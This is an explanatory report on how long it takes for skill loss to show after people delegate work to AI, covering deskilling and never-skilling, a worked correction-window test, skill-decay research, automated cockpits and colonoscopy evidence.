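# Time lags between delegating work to AI and observable loss of human capacity

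## What the delays are and why they matter for correction

When people hand a task to an artificial intelligence (AI) system, they usually practise it less. Over time they may lose the ability to do it themselves, and newcomers may never acquire it. Neither loss is immediate, and people have little reason to check for either while the AI works well, so there is a lag between the decision to delegate and the point when someone can see the loss. Medical researchers study this lag for single skills, such as reading a scan. Some AI researchers worry about it on a much larger scale, where people gradually lose influence over their economy and government. In both settings, the practical question is whether people notice the loss early enough to repair it.

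### A screening department hands over its reading

Breast screening is a good place to observe this sequence because it has already begun handing work to AI. Norway's programme invites about 680,000 women every two years, and about three-quarters of them attend. Two radiologists independently read every mammogram, or breast X-ray (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026). That makes roughly 255,000 examinations and half a million readings a year, in a country short of breast radiologists. Their paper, *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, examines how much of this work would disappear if AI replaced one of the two readers.

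In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced the first regulatory clearance anywhere for AI that closes a screening case with no radiologist looking at it, according to Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*. The clearance applies in the European Union and covers examinations that the AI classes as clearly normal. All others still go to at least one radiologist. Vara says around 97% of screening mammograms turn out normal. The AI will presumably close fewer than that, since some healthy breasts do not look clearly healthy, but it could still take over a large part of radiologists' daily reading.

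Imagine a department that adopts such a system. In the first year it sees only benefits, as the backlog shrinks and the radiologists spend their time on difficult images. But they now see few ordinary ones, and suppose that radiologists need regular practice on ordinary images to stay accurate. After three years they would do noticeably worse than before on a full, unsorted day's work, but nobody gives them one. Two years later a software fault takes the AI down for a week, the radiologists read everything themselves, and they call back far more healthy women than the department used to. A review rules out the new scanners and a change in the patients as causes. Management takes another two years to agree on a remedy, find the hours and rewrite the rota. Every radiologist then spends a day a week reading unsorted images without the AI, and the skill starts to come back seven years after the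 department adopted the system.

### What people can do without the tool

Unassisted capacity is what a person, an organisation or a society can do when the AI is not available. In the imaginary department, it is the radiologists' accuracy during the week of the fault. On every other day, the department's results reflect radiologists and AI together, which can improve while unassisted capacity falls. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives a similar reading of the evidence so far, that people are often more capable with AI but may be less capable than before when they work alone. The evidence for that possible decline is thin. It comes mainly from a contested study, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, in which Polish endoscopists' detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI came into routine use.

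A screening department needs readers who can cope when the AI is down and who can tell when it is wrong. Even as the AI becomes more dependable, the department still needs people who can catch its errors. For some other tasks, losing human capacity surely doesn't matter if the AI is always available.

Delegating work to AI can reduce human capacity through deskilling, the loss of a skill a person once had, or never-skilling, the failure to acquire a skill because AI did the work through which people learn it. *AI In Dental Education*, following a *Nature Medicine* article, assigns never-skilling to people in training and deskilling to experienced clinicians. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, finds this division less clear, because a senior doctor who meets an unfamiliar condition is a novice in that condition. If the AI supplies the diagnosis first, the doctor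 may never learn to recognise it. Doctors may also rely on AI most in these unfamiliar cases, which have the most to teach them.

The distinction matters because the two losses may take different amounts of time to repair. A rusty doctor and one who never learned can perform the same on a single test without AI. But memory research suggests that people tend to relearn forgotten material faster than they learn new material, so Greengrass predicts that the rusty doctor will recover quickly and the other will have no such head start. This prediction is untested and concerns diagnostic reasoning. The framework sets aside purely perceptual skills, so applying it to mammograms is a further stretch. If it does hold, a department of rusty radiologists needs refresher sessions, while one that trained with AI from the start needs a full training programme and someone who can teach it.

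### The three delays and the correction window

The onset delay is the time from delegation until unassisted capacity has fallen by an amount that matters. How large a fall matters is a judgement that depends on the job. A decline that is acceptable in someone using a spell-checker could be unacceptable in someone looking for tumours. Loss can also begin before delegation. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that firms and individuals have less reason to invest in a human skill as soon as they expect AI to take it over. A junior doctor who expects machines to read mammograms may choose another specialty before any hospital has bought one. The onset delay for never-skilling, measured from delegation, could therefore be very short, because part of the loss has already happened.

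The detection delay follows the fall in capacity and lasts until someone can show that the fall has happened. Suspicion is not enough, because a department will not change its rota without evidence. Opinions differ on how long this takes. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which deals with medical training, calls deskilling the most visible kind of failure and in principle the simplest to correct, because assessment scores drop and the remedy is to restore the missing practice. Jacob Sherson, who directs the Center for Hybrid Intelligence at Aarhus University, expects nearly the opposite, predicting in *The AI Deskilling Paradox* (Communications of the ACM) that deskilling will be visible "only in hindsight". Much of the disagreement is probably due to differences in who is tested. Scores can reveal deskilling only where people are still tested without the AI, as medical schools can do with their students.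 The imaginary radiologists took no such test, and their department found out through a breakdown.

The response delay is the time from detection until a remedy is in force. Budgets and rotas account for some of it. For governments, *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) points to competition for attention. When engagement determines what people see, sudden and emotional events draw attention away from risks that build slowly and quietly, and officials feel pressure to act visibly on the latest emergency. They get little reward for preventive work, so they put off structural repairs. On this account, a proven loss can go without a remedy for a long time simply because it never becomes urgent.

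The total delay is the sum of the onset, detection and response delays. In the imaginary department, it was 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 years.

Rebuilding time is the time needed to restore the lost capacity once the remedy is in force. It is not part of the total delay, but it affects the correction window, which runs from delegation to the last point when rebuilding could practically begin. Suppose rebuilding takes five years and only radiologists who learned to read scans before the AI arrived can teach the skill. If the last of them retires fifteen years after delegation, rebuilding has to begin by year ten, so the window is ten years. There is less time to notice the loss of a skill that takes longer to teach. If rebuilding took eight years, the window would be seven.

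### The test, worked twice

Correction is possible if the total delay is shorter than the correction window:

onset delay + detection delay + response delay < correction window

The table applies this to the department above and to a second one, using only invented numbers. In the second department, the AI never fails long enough to expose the problem, and the managers argue longer about the cause.

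| Years after delegation (invented figures) | First department | Second department |
|---|---|---|
| Onset delay | 3 | 3 |
| Detection delay | 2 | 6 |
| Response delay | 2 | 3 |
| Total delay | 7 | 12 |
| Correction window | 10 | 10 |
| Result | Passes with 3 years to spare | Fails by 2 years |

The second department puts its remedy in force in year twelve. Its last qualified teacher leaves three years later, and the training takes five.

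That failure is not quite as final as the arithmetic suggests. The word "practically" matters in the definition because most windows close gradually, as repair gets more expensive each year until nobody will pay for it. The department could still hire radiologists from elsewhere or persuade retired ones to return, but these options depend on other hospitals having kept the skill, and there would be nobody to hire if they had all bought the same system in the same year.

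If the second department had discovered the loss in three years instead of six, its total delay would have been nine years and it would have passed, even if its managers had acted no faster.

Slower fading can leave less time for correction. The clock starts at delegation, and in this example retirements fix the end of the window. If the first department's onset delay were six years instead of three, its total delay would be ten years, which is no longer shorter than the window. However, slower fading also means that less capacity has been lost by any given date. A department can avoid the problem by keeping some unaided reading from the start, but that is prevention, which the test does not cover.

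Real delays span a range. If the first department's detection delay could be two to six years, its total delay is between seven and eleven years, and whether it passes depends on chance.

### Exponential decay and half-life

The onset delay depends on how fast capacity falls, and the simplest model of falling is exponential decay. A quantity decays exponentially when it loses the same fraction of whatever is left in each equal stretch of time. The absolute losses shrink as the quantity shrinks. In symbols, if C₀ is the capacity at delegation, the capacity t years later is

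C(t) = C₀ × e^(−kt)

where e is the constant 2.718… and k is the rate, the proportion being lost per year at any given moment. People express the same speed in two other ways. The time constant is 1/k, the time after which about 37% remains. The half-life is the time after which half remains, and it equals about 0.69 time constants. After two half-lives a quarter remains, after three an eighth.

Suppose the radiologists' skill decays at a rate of 7.5% a year, another invented figure. The time constant is then 13.3 years and the half-life 9.2 years. If the loss that matters is a fifth of the skill, the onset delay is about three years, as in the table. In general, losing a fifth takes about a third of a half-life, so the onset delay can be estimated from the half-life.

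Skill keeps decaying past the threshold while people find out about the loss and decide what to do. When the first department's remedy takes effect in year seven, about 59% of the original skill remains, so the loss is twice the threshold for a serious loss. In the second department, at year twelve, about 41% remains.

A half-life is a convenient summary when the proportional rate of loss stays roughly constant, but many things don't decay this way. A team whose members are all fifty may lose nobody for a decade and then lose everyone within a few years. A skill may drop steeply at first and then level off, in which case a half-life estimated from the early months will exaggerate the later loss. Whether the rate is constant therefore has to be checked case by case.

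### Why anyone doubts that there is time

Societies have usually dealt with the side effects of technology by noticing what goes wrong and fixing it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to leave time for this. They think its effects will spread over decades, as fast as people and institutions change their habits. They cite the curbs on trading that followed the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market plunge in which automated trading is thought to have played a part. In their newsletter of the same name, they add that harms arise when people deploy AI, which gives individuals, firms and governments many chances to step in. The Flash Crash was abrupt and public, however, so it shows how regulators respond to a harm that is already obvious.

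Kulveit and colleagues doubt that a slow loss of human influence would give any clear warning. In their account of what they call gradual disempowerment, economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also need human work and thought, which gives them a reason to keep people educated, paid and reasonably content. If AI does the work better or more cheaply, that need disappears, and deliberate steering weakens with it. For instance, a state that lives on taxes from AI profits needs its citizens less and so has less reason to represent them.

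This loss of human capacity can happen without any AI planning it. Each firm or government delegates a little more because its competitors do, and those that hold back lose ground. Economic changes can also influence politics and culture, since companies that profit from replacing workers can use the proceeds to shape policy and public opinion in favour of more replacement. Meanwhile, output may keep growing, so the usual economic figures look healthy. There may be no crash or obvious moment to react, and the eventual loss could disable the mechanisms people would use to reverse it.

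This argument is about mechanisms and incentives, with no measurement of how long any step would take. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technical progress and neglect how society shapes that progress. Kulveit and colleagues believe that intervention is still possible. They call first for measurement, including of the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the share of widely consumed culture that humans still create.

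## How fast skills fade without practice

The onset delay depends on how quickly people lose a skill they have stopped using, which psychologists have measured for more than a century. In the usual experiment, people learn a task, take a test, stop practicing for days or months, and take the test again. The drop in their scores is the loss. Participants usually stop because the researchers ask them to, whereas someone who delegates to AI often keeps practicing a little. Researchers have only recently begun to study that situation in the field, and most of the available figures still come from the older experiments.

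### Measuring a loss in standard deviations

Experiments on typing, juggling and resuscitation produce scores in different units, so reviewers convert each loss into standard deviations, a measure of how far people's scores typically lie from their group's average. If newly trained radiologists find 80 out of 100 tumours on average, with a standard deviation of five, an average radiologist who loses one standard deviation will find 75. If scores follow the usual bell curve, 84% of the group did better than that at the end of training. The same loss would take someone from the 90th percentile of those scores to about the 61st.

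A loss measured in standard deviations does not show what share of a skill has gone. If the radiologists' scores had been twice as spread out, a loss of one standard deviation would mean ten more missed tumours instead of five. Reviewers need the share to calculate a half-life, so they have to compare the loss with something else, such as how much people gained in training.

### What the two main reviews found

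The best-known meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) of skill loss is *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, by Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998). It uses 189 data points from 53 articles. According to its summary, the loss ranges from about zero just after training to 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. A drop of 1.4 standard deviations puts the average person below about 92% of the group as it was after training. That is a much larger loss than the 8% implied by the summary's statement that the average participant was by then performing at "less than 92%" of the earlier level.

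The detailed results are less regular than the summary: the estimated loss is 1.27 after more than a year, based on only three data points, and even higher after one to two weeks. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, applied the same method to studies published by 1998 but kept only skills that involve bodily movement. The table compares the 1998 results with Tatel's results for accuracy, with the number of data points in brackets.

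| Length of break | Loss in SDs, all skills (1998) | Loss in SDs, motor skills (Tatel) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 days (Tatel: 7 or fewer) | 1.01 (89) | 0.13 (91) |
| 8 to 14 days | 1.52 (13) | 0.75 (9) |
| 15 to 28 days | 0.93 (19) | 0.66 (14) |
| 29 to 90 days | 0.65 (33) | 0.71 (67) |
| 91 to 180 days | 1.39 (7) | 0.18 (2) |
| 181 to 365 days | 1.03 (11) | 1.12 (6) |
| More than 365 days | 1.27 (3) | 2.51 (7) |

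In the first week, the two estimates differ almost eightfold. Tatel suspects this is because the 1998 data included tasks such as memorising nonsense syllables, which people forget quickly. For breaks of six months to a year, both estimates are close to one standard deviation, though neither is based on many studies.

In *Procedural skill retention and decay*, Tatel and Ackerman (2025) pooled a much larger dataset of 1,344 effect sizes (each a measured change in a group's performance) from 457 reports. They fitted a line through all of them rather than sorting breaks into categories. The loss grew by 0.08 standard deviations a month for accuracy and 0.06 for speed. The difference between those rates could be chance, because the plausible ranges in Tatel's earlier analysis of nearly the same data overlapped, at 0.06 to 0.10 for accuracy and 0.02 to 0.11 for speed.

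Training had raised accuracy by about 1.5 standard deviations and speed by about 1.9. Tatel and Ackerman estimate that people lose half of those gains after about 6.5 months for accuracy and 13 months for speed. These are the closest estimates to a measured half-life for a newly learned motor skill. They are much shorter than the 9.2 years assumed for the hypothetical screening department, but those radiologists were experienced and still read some images.

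### Why the line has to bend

A loss of 0.08 a month cannot go on indefinitely. Training had raised accuracy by only 1.5 standard deviations, and the fitted line reaches a loss of that size soon after 15 months. Beyond that point, it implies that former trainees would be less accurate than they were before training. At two years, the implied loss is 2.1 standard deviations.

Only 14 of the 493 breaks in Tatel's main dataset were longer than a year, and nearly half were shorter than a week, so the data provide little evidence about long breaks. Tatel left two studies with breaks of five and ten years out of the fit because such distant points would have skewed the monthly rate. Curves fitted the accuracy data better than a straight line, but they implied that skill starts to recover at some stage of disuse, so Tatel kept the line. The line is a reasonable summary of the first year or so.

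Real losses presumably level off, but it is hard to say when. *The Doing* (Gawron, 2019), a review of skill retention research, describes a 1973 test in which 15 naval aviators made simulated carrier landings. Those who had not flown for a year did slightly worse than current pilots, and those who had not flown for two years did no worse than the one-year group. But in a 1971 study of commercial pilots, performance on check flights kept falling until about five and a half years after certification.

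### What changes the rate

Cognitive skills seem to fade faster than physical ones. In 1998, Arthur and colleagues found an average loss of 1.15 standard deviations on cognitive tasks, which involve problem solving and decisions, against 0.75 on physical tasks. The newer monthly rates come from the 2025 review, which covers only procedural skills with a motor component, such as suturing. Tatel also excluded visual search, which is a large part of reading a mammogram. Applying the monthly rates to judgement, diagnosis or writing therefore requires caution. The 1998 comparison suggests that those skills may fade faster, but it averages over all lengths of break, so it doesn't provide a monthly rate to use instead.

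The average probably overstates how fast working skills fade, because it includes laboratory tasks. In Tatel's analysis, accuracy fell 0.11 standard deviations a month faster on artificial tasks than on real-world ones, a gap larger than the overall rate of decline. People also retained complex tasks better than simple ones. Because real-world tasks tend to be more complex, the data cannot show whether realism or complexity protects the skill.

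Overlearning, which means practising beyond the point of first getting a task right, also affects how fast skills fade. In one experiment that Gawron describes, students learned to balance on an unstable platform. Four weeks later, those who had done 200% extra practice had retained the skill better than those who had done no extra practice. Arthur and colleagues found almost no effect, but only 30 of their data points included information on overlearning, and the amount of extra practice varied little.

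The older literature also disagrees about how extra training helps. A 1976 review cited in Gawron's survey concluded that people forget about the same amount whatever their starting level, so the better trained finish higher only because they start higher. But in a simulated space mission, a group with 60 training trials lost twice as much skill as a group with 120. Either way, a highly skilled person takes longer to fall below a fixed standard. The pooled studies mostly follow people who have just finished training, so skill loss probably takes longer to appear in someone with twenty years' experience than the studies' averages suggest.

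Even a little practice may help. When people had occasional chances to perform the task during the break, their accuracy fell more slowly, by 0.06 standard deviations a month in Tatel's data. These chances had no clear benefit for speed. A worker who delegates most but not all of a job may therefore keep more skill than the studies of complete disuse imply.

The measured rate also depends on the test. Arthur and colleagues report a loss three times as large for accuracy as for speed, but people can trade one for the other. A surgeon back from leave may avoid errors by working slowly, so an error count alone would miss the decline. Recognition tests show slightly less loss than recall tests. Changing the place or procedure of the test more than doubled the apparent loss, although that result comes from just four data points.

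People also relearn while they are being tested, so an average of ten attempts can hide a very poor first one. Tatel found 122 results in which people did better after more than a week without practice than at the end of training, and takes them as a sign that the literature underestimates skill loss.

In medicine, the time until a decline shows up varies a good deal. *Surgery and technical skill decay*, a review, finds no single timeframe and puts the earliest reported loss at 11 weeks, for medical students doing the harder keyhole-surgery tasks. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia* gives six to eight months for keyhole surgery, four to six months for defibrillation and emergency airway management, and more than a year for inserting dialysis catheters. Some of this variation must come from when researchers retested people, since a study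 that first retests at six months cannot detect a loss at three.

### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

Airline pilots are a closer match for people who delegate to AI, because they stay at work while automation does much of the flying. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator and switched off different automated systems. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. Only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display showing which control inputs to make) switched off. None practised navigating by the older radio beacons.

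The pilots' manual flying skills had held up well. When they flew an arrival without either automated system, they strayed from one of 48 assigned courses, seven of 48 speeds and five of 48 altitudes. With everything automated, they strayed from zero, four and one, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Casner and colleagues call the remaining weakness "rustiness".

The pilots did worse at navigation. Nearly all could still operate the radio equipment, but many lost track of where they were or what came next. Casner told Inside Science that keeping track of this mentally is "flat-out intellectual work." Seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which a pilot who cannot see the runway must abandon the landing. Six did not fly the published heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error.

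The pilots also had trouble diagnosing faults. The researchers secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures and then made instruments fail. The pilots almost always noticed something was wrong. But when an altimeter gave false readings, five did not check it against the others in the cockpit, and all five left their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading failed, 15 of the 16 flew on until the stall warning went off, and half of the group set it off at least four times.

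Casner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that found a similar split. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, stopped all their flying and tested them four months later. The pilots' hand-eye skills had survived, but their ability to recall procedures and keep track of the flight had deteriorated significantly. Current rules reflect this difference. A pilot can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone by sight, but may not fly on instruments after six months of inactivity.

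The 2014 results cannot be used to calculate a yearly rate of skill loss, because the researchers tested each pilot on a single day and had no earlier score to compare. Seven of the 16 pilots (44%) made an error, but perhaps a quarter would have made the same mistake when they still practised every week. Any decline could also have happened entirely in the first year without practice. The 44% figure also does not measure how much skill any one pilot had lost. Mengelkoch's team tested the same people before and after, so their experiment does provide evidence of a serious loss of cognitive flying skill within four months.

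Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots can preserve these skills by closely following what the automation does. In the simulator, pilots whose thoughts wandered more often made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). This fits the idea, but pilots who daydream may also simply fly worse during the test.

### How fast a lost skill comes back

People usually regain a skill faster than they first learned it. A 1972 review that Gawron quotes found that relearning typically took fewer than half the original number of training trials. The commercial pilots in the 1971 study needed 25 minutes of ground instruction and an hour and a half in the air to regain proficiency.

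An experiment shows that some parts of a skill return sooner than others. Schildt, Pohjola and colleagues (2026), in *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, retested 25 medical students who had taken an eight-hour course in stitching under magnification and then hardly practised for a year. Their median time for the task had risen from 28.5 to 34.1 minutes and their median error count from 42 to 56, but they had kept about 76% of the speed they gained on the course and 68% of the reduction in errors. The line fitted to the pooled studies predicts that only about half of the speed gain and a fifth of the accuracy gain would remain after a year.

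The students then rested for about five minutes and tried again. Their speed returned to its level at the end of the course, but the quality of their work did not fully recover. Part of the apparent loss may have come from the lack of a warm-up, which they had done before the earlier tests.

People can relearn manual skills quickly, perhaps within hours. This agrees with Greengrass's prediction that a rusty doctor will recover faster than a newcomer can learn, but the evidence does not cover diagnosis. Fast relearning is also little help when the first attempt must succeed. Tatel gives the example of resuscitation, where the patient may not survive the rescuer's poor early compressions.

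### A law of learning and forgetting

Most people who work with AI neither stop practising completely nor practise as much as before. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, offer a formula for this middle ground, which they use to study when firms adopt AI at the cost of their workers' long-run productivity. Let S be a worker's skill, Smax the most that worker could reach and u the share of the work delegated to AI, from 0 to 1. The constant k sets how fast skill changes. Then

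dS/dt = k(1 − u)(Smax − S) − kuS

The left side is the rate at which skill changes. On the right, the worker learns from the share of work still done by hand, and learns more the further skill lies below its maximum. The term kuS is the forgetting that comes with delegated work. Multiplying out the brackets gives a shorter form:

dS/dt = k[Smax(1 − u) − S]

Skill therefore moves towards a resting level of Smax(1 − u) and closes the same proportion of the remaining gap in each equal stretch of time. A worker who delegates half of the job ends up at half of their potential. For someone who starts at full skill, with Smax set to 1, the solution is

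S(t) = 1 − u(1 − e^(−kt))

With k = 0.3 a year and u = 0.5, skill falls from 1 to about 0.87 after one year and 0.70 after three, then approaches 0.5. Caosun and Aral used this k as an illustrative value to draw their graphs and did not measure it in any group of workers. The next table shows the results for other values of u with the same k.

| Share delegated (u) | Skill after 1 year | Skill after 5 years | Eventual skill | Time to lose a fifth |
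|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 5.4 years |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.5 | 1.7 years |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.7 years |

Under this law, if the loss that matters is one fifth, a worker who delegates less than a fifth of the job never reaches it. The amount of delegation therefore determines whether there is an onset delay and how long it lasts.

The pooled experiments suggest that k is higher than 0.3 a year for newly learned motor skills. With everything delegated, k = 0.3 gives a half-life of 2.3 years, while Tatel and Ackerman estimate half-lives of 6.5 months for accuracy and 13 months for speed. If those losses were exponential, k would be about 1.3 a year for accuracy and 0.6 a year for speed. Experienced workers may well lose their skills more slowly.

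The law also probably overestimates the loss for people who keep some practice. It makes the eventual loss proportional to the share of work delegated, but the airline pilots kept most of their manual skill with very little practice flying without automation.

A bigger problem is that the law treats relearning the same as first learning. With k = 0.3, a worker who has fallen to 0.5 and gives up AI entirely needs 2.3 years to regain half of the lost skill, whereas the medical students regained their speed after a single repeat attempt. A newcomer who had only ever reached 0.5 would improve along the same path as this worker. Caosun and Aral report that their main results hold if learning and forgetting happen at different rates, but the new learning rate would still be the same for both workers.

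## Skill loss measured in people who work with AI

Caosun and Aral chose the value of the rate k in their law of learning and forgetting only as an illustration. To measure it, researchers need to test people who have worked with AI on the same kind of task without it, and few have done so. The people tested had used AI for between ten minutes and three years, though one case involving an older technology covers more than a decade. The shorter studies mostly follow people who are still learning, so they are evidence about never-skilling. Evidence of deskilling has to come from experienced workers, and most of it comes from studies of colonoscopy.

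### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments with people recruited online in the United States. In the first, everyone worked through 12 fraction problems. One group had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar, with the solutions already loaded, so typing "answer?" was enough to get one. The AI then disappeared without warning, and both groups tried three more problems unaided. The AI group solved 57% of them, compared with 74% for the control group, and skipped more, 20% against 11%.

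Part of that gap is probably an artefact. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could solve three by copying its answers. Exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only six of the 191 in the AI group, which left the control group stronger. The second experiment instead screened everyone with an unaided pretest. Among the 585 people who remained, the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to six (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. The third experiment tested reading comprehension, with a final sample of 168 people. Those who had used AI answered 76% of the last questions correctly, against 89% for the others, and skipped 8%, against 1%.

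How people use the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. The groups had similar pretest scores, but people chose how to use the AI, and perhaps the more diligent ones chose hints.

People are unlikely to forget fractions in fifteen minutes, but the control group had just practised on a series of problems, with corrections, while many in the AI group had practised very little. Liu and colleagues also suggest that people get used to instant answers, so working alone starts to feel harder. Participants lost no money by giving up, because their pay did not depend on correct answers. The researchers tested everyone immediately, and the effect may have disappeared by that evening.

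### People who are still learning

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised trial in which software developers used an unfamiliar programming library, with or without an AI assistant. According to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, 52 engineers did one basic coding task and then took a quiz on it. Engineers who had the assistant for the task averaged 50% on the quiz, and those who didn't averaged 67%. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code, the skill they would need to check an AI's work.

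The assistant did not save a significant amount of time on average. Participants who handed over the whole task were somewhat faster, but they learned little about the library. Shen and Tamkin identified six ways of working with the assistant. In three of them, people stayed mentally engaged and learned well.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a larger and longer trial with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students. One group practised with a chatbot that would give answers, another with an AI tutor that guided them through the problem, and a control group without AI (Tsipursky 2026, *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*). During practice, the chatbot group scored 48% higher than the control group and the tutor group scored 127% higher. But on a later exam without AI, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than the control group.

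The tutor group did far better in practice than the students who had never used AI, but only about as well on the exam. Catrinescu (2026), in *The Capability Transfer*, notes that both tools used the same model, so the harm came from how the chatbot was set up. The tutor withheld solutions and prompted students to do their own working, which prevented a loss but did not teach them more than ordinary practice did.

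These tests came soon after the teaching, but Barcaui (2025) tested undergraduates after a longer delay in a randomised trial. Caosun and Aral report that students who had used ChatGPT for learning retained significantly less after 45 days than those who had learned without it. The shortfall can therefore last for weeks, at least when students have no particular reason to relearn the material.

These trials show why the onset delay for never-skilling is hard to compare with the delay for deskilling. Learners have no existing skill to protect them, so the shortfall begins with the first lesson that AI does for them and becomes large enough to matter as AI does more of their lessons.

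AI can also leave people better at their jobs. Tsipursky describes a study of 5,172 customer support agents in which an AI assistant that suggested replies during live conversations raised the number of problems they resolved per hour by 15% on average, with larger gains for newer and less skilled agents. When the assistant went down, agents who had been using it kept some of the improvement. The outages were accidental and happened at one company, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised test. Tsipursky argues that agents learn because they edit a suggestion, see how the customer reacts and apply the lesson to the next case, whereas students who copy a solution skip the exercise. No trial has yet directly compared these two ways of working.

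Evidence is also lacking on how doctors perform without AI after training with it. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pools five randomised trials with 3,158 patients. AI helped these doctors find more precancerous growths while they were using it. The review names their performance without AI after such training as the priority for future research.

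### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen during the procedure. Because the centres were taking part in a trial, the system switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the researchers could measure unassisted performance during ordinary work. They compared unassisted procedures from the three months before the AI arrived with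 those from the three months after, leaving out the first 100 procedures at each centre.

The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%) before the AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before.

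The fall also varied between doctors and centres. Among the 14 male doctors, who did nearly three-quarters of the procedures, detection fell by 2.9 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Among the five women it fell by 15.1 points, from 37.5% to 22.4%. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The number of advanced adenomas found per procedure hardly changed.

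This observational study compared two periods. The trial assigned AI to particular days, but no group of doctors worked without AI throughout, so anything else that changed that winter could have affected the result. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that this extra workload might explain the result. The figures may exaggerate the increase in workload, because they leave out the screening procedures that the doctors had stopped doing.

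Patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which tends to lower detection, and more of them were men, which tends to raise it. Adjusting for both left the result almost unchanged. But the researchers could not adjust for information missing from the records. The reason for referral was unknown for more than a third of the patients, and the records did not include withdrawal time, which is how long the doctor spends inspecting the bowel while removing the scope. Withdrawal times would have shown whether busier doctors were hurrying.

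Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures, a lower rate than before they had AI. That difference could be chance. If it is real, lost skill could explain it, but so could a heavier workload or a different mix of patients, since any of these would lower detection both with and without AI. Randomised trials of AI often compare doctors' results with and without it during the same period. Budzyń and colleagues infer that these trials exaggerate AI's benefit if using it makes the same doctors worse when they work without it.

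The study ended while the centres were still using AI, so it cannot show whether detection would have returned to 28.4% after a few months without AI. Catrinescu adds that three months is too short for doctors to hear about most of the growths they missed, some of which come to light only when a cancer appears between examinations. The study therefore could not distinguish a lost skill from a careless habit that such feedback would soon correct. *Augmentation or erosion?*, the October 2026 review, classes the Polish result as a "signal", its label for findings from a single study or a design open to confounding.

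### What rate of forgetting would explain the fall

Suppose for a moment that the whole fall was forgetting. If the detection rate is a fair measure of skill, the doctors kept 22.4/28.4 of it, or 78.9%, after a quarter of a year. Under Caosun and Aral's law, a doctor who delegates everything would satisfy

e^(−0.25k) = 0.789

which gives k = 0.95 a year. These doctors did not delegate everything. In the second period, 734 of the 1,382 procedures used AI, or 53%, so a delegated share of one half is closer to what happened:

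1 − 0.5(1 − e^(−0.25k)) = 0.789

This gives k = 2.2 a year. The value of k has to be higher because the doctors were still practising half of the time, which slows the loss under the law. The next table repeats the calculation for both ends of the confidence interval, keeping the initial rate at 28.4%.

| Fall in detection | k if doctors delegated everything | k if they delegated half |
|---|---|---|
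| 1.6 points | 0.23 a year | 0.48 a year |
| 6.0 points (the estimate) | 0.95 a year | 2.2 a year |
| 10.5 points | 1.8 a year | 5.4 a year |

All of these rates come from a model, and they may be too low. The 22.4% figure is an average over the second period, so the typical procedure took place about halfway through it. Counting six weeks of forgetting instead of three months would roughly double every rate in the table.

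By comparison, Tatel and Ackerman's pooled experiments implied a k of about 1.3 a year for accuracy, among new trainees who had mostly stopped practising. It would be odd if doctors with decades of experience, who still did half their procedures unaided, forgot almost twice as fast. The comparison is loose, because the pooled experiments left out visual search, which is much of what a doctor does in a colonoscopy. The low end of the confidence interval also implies an ordinary rate.

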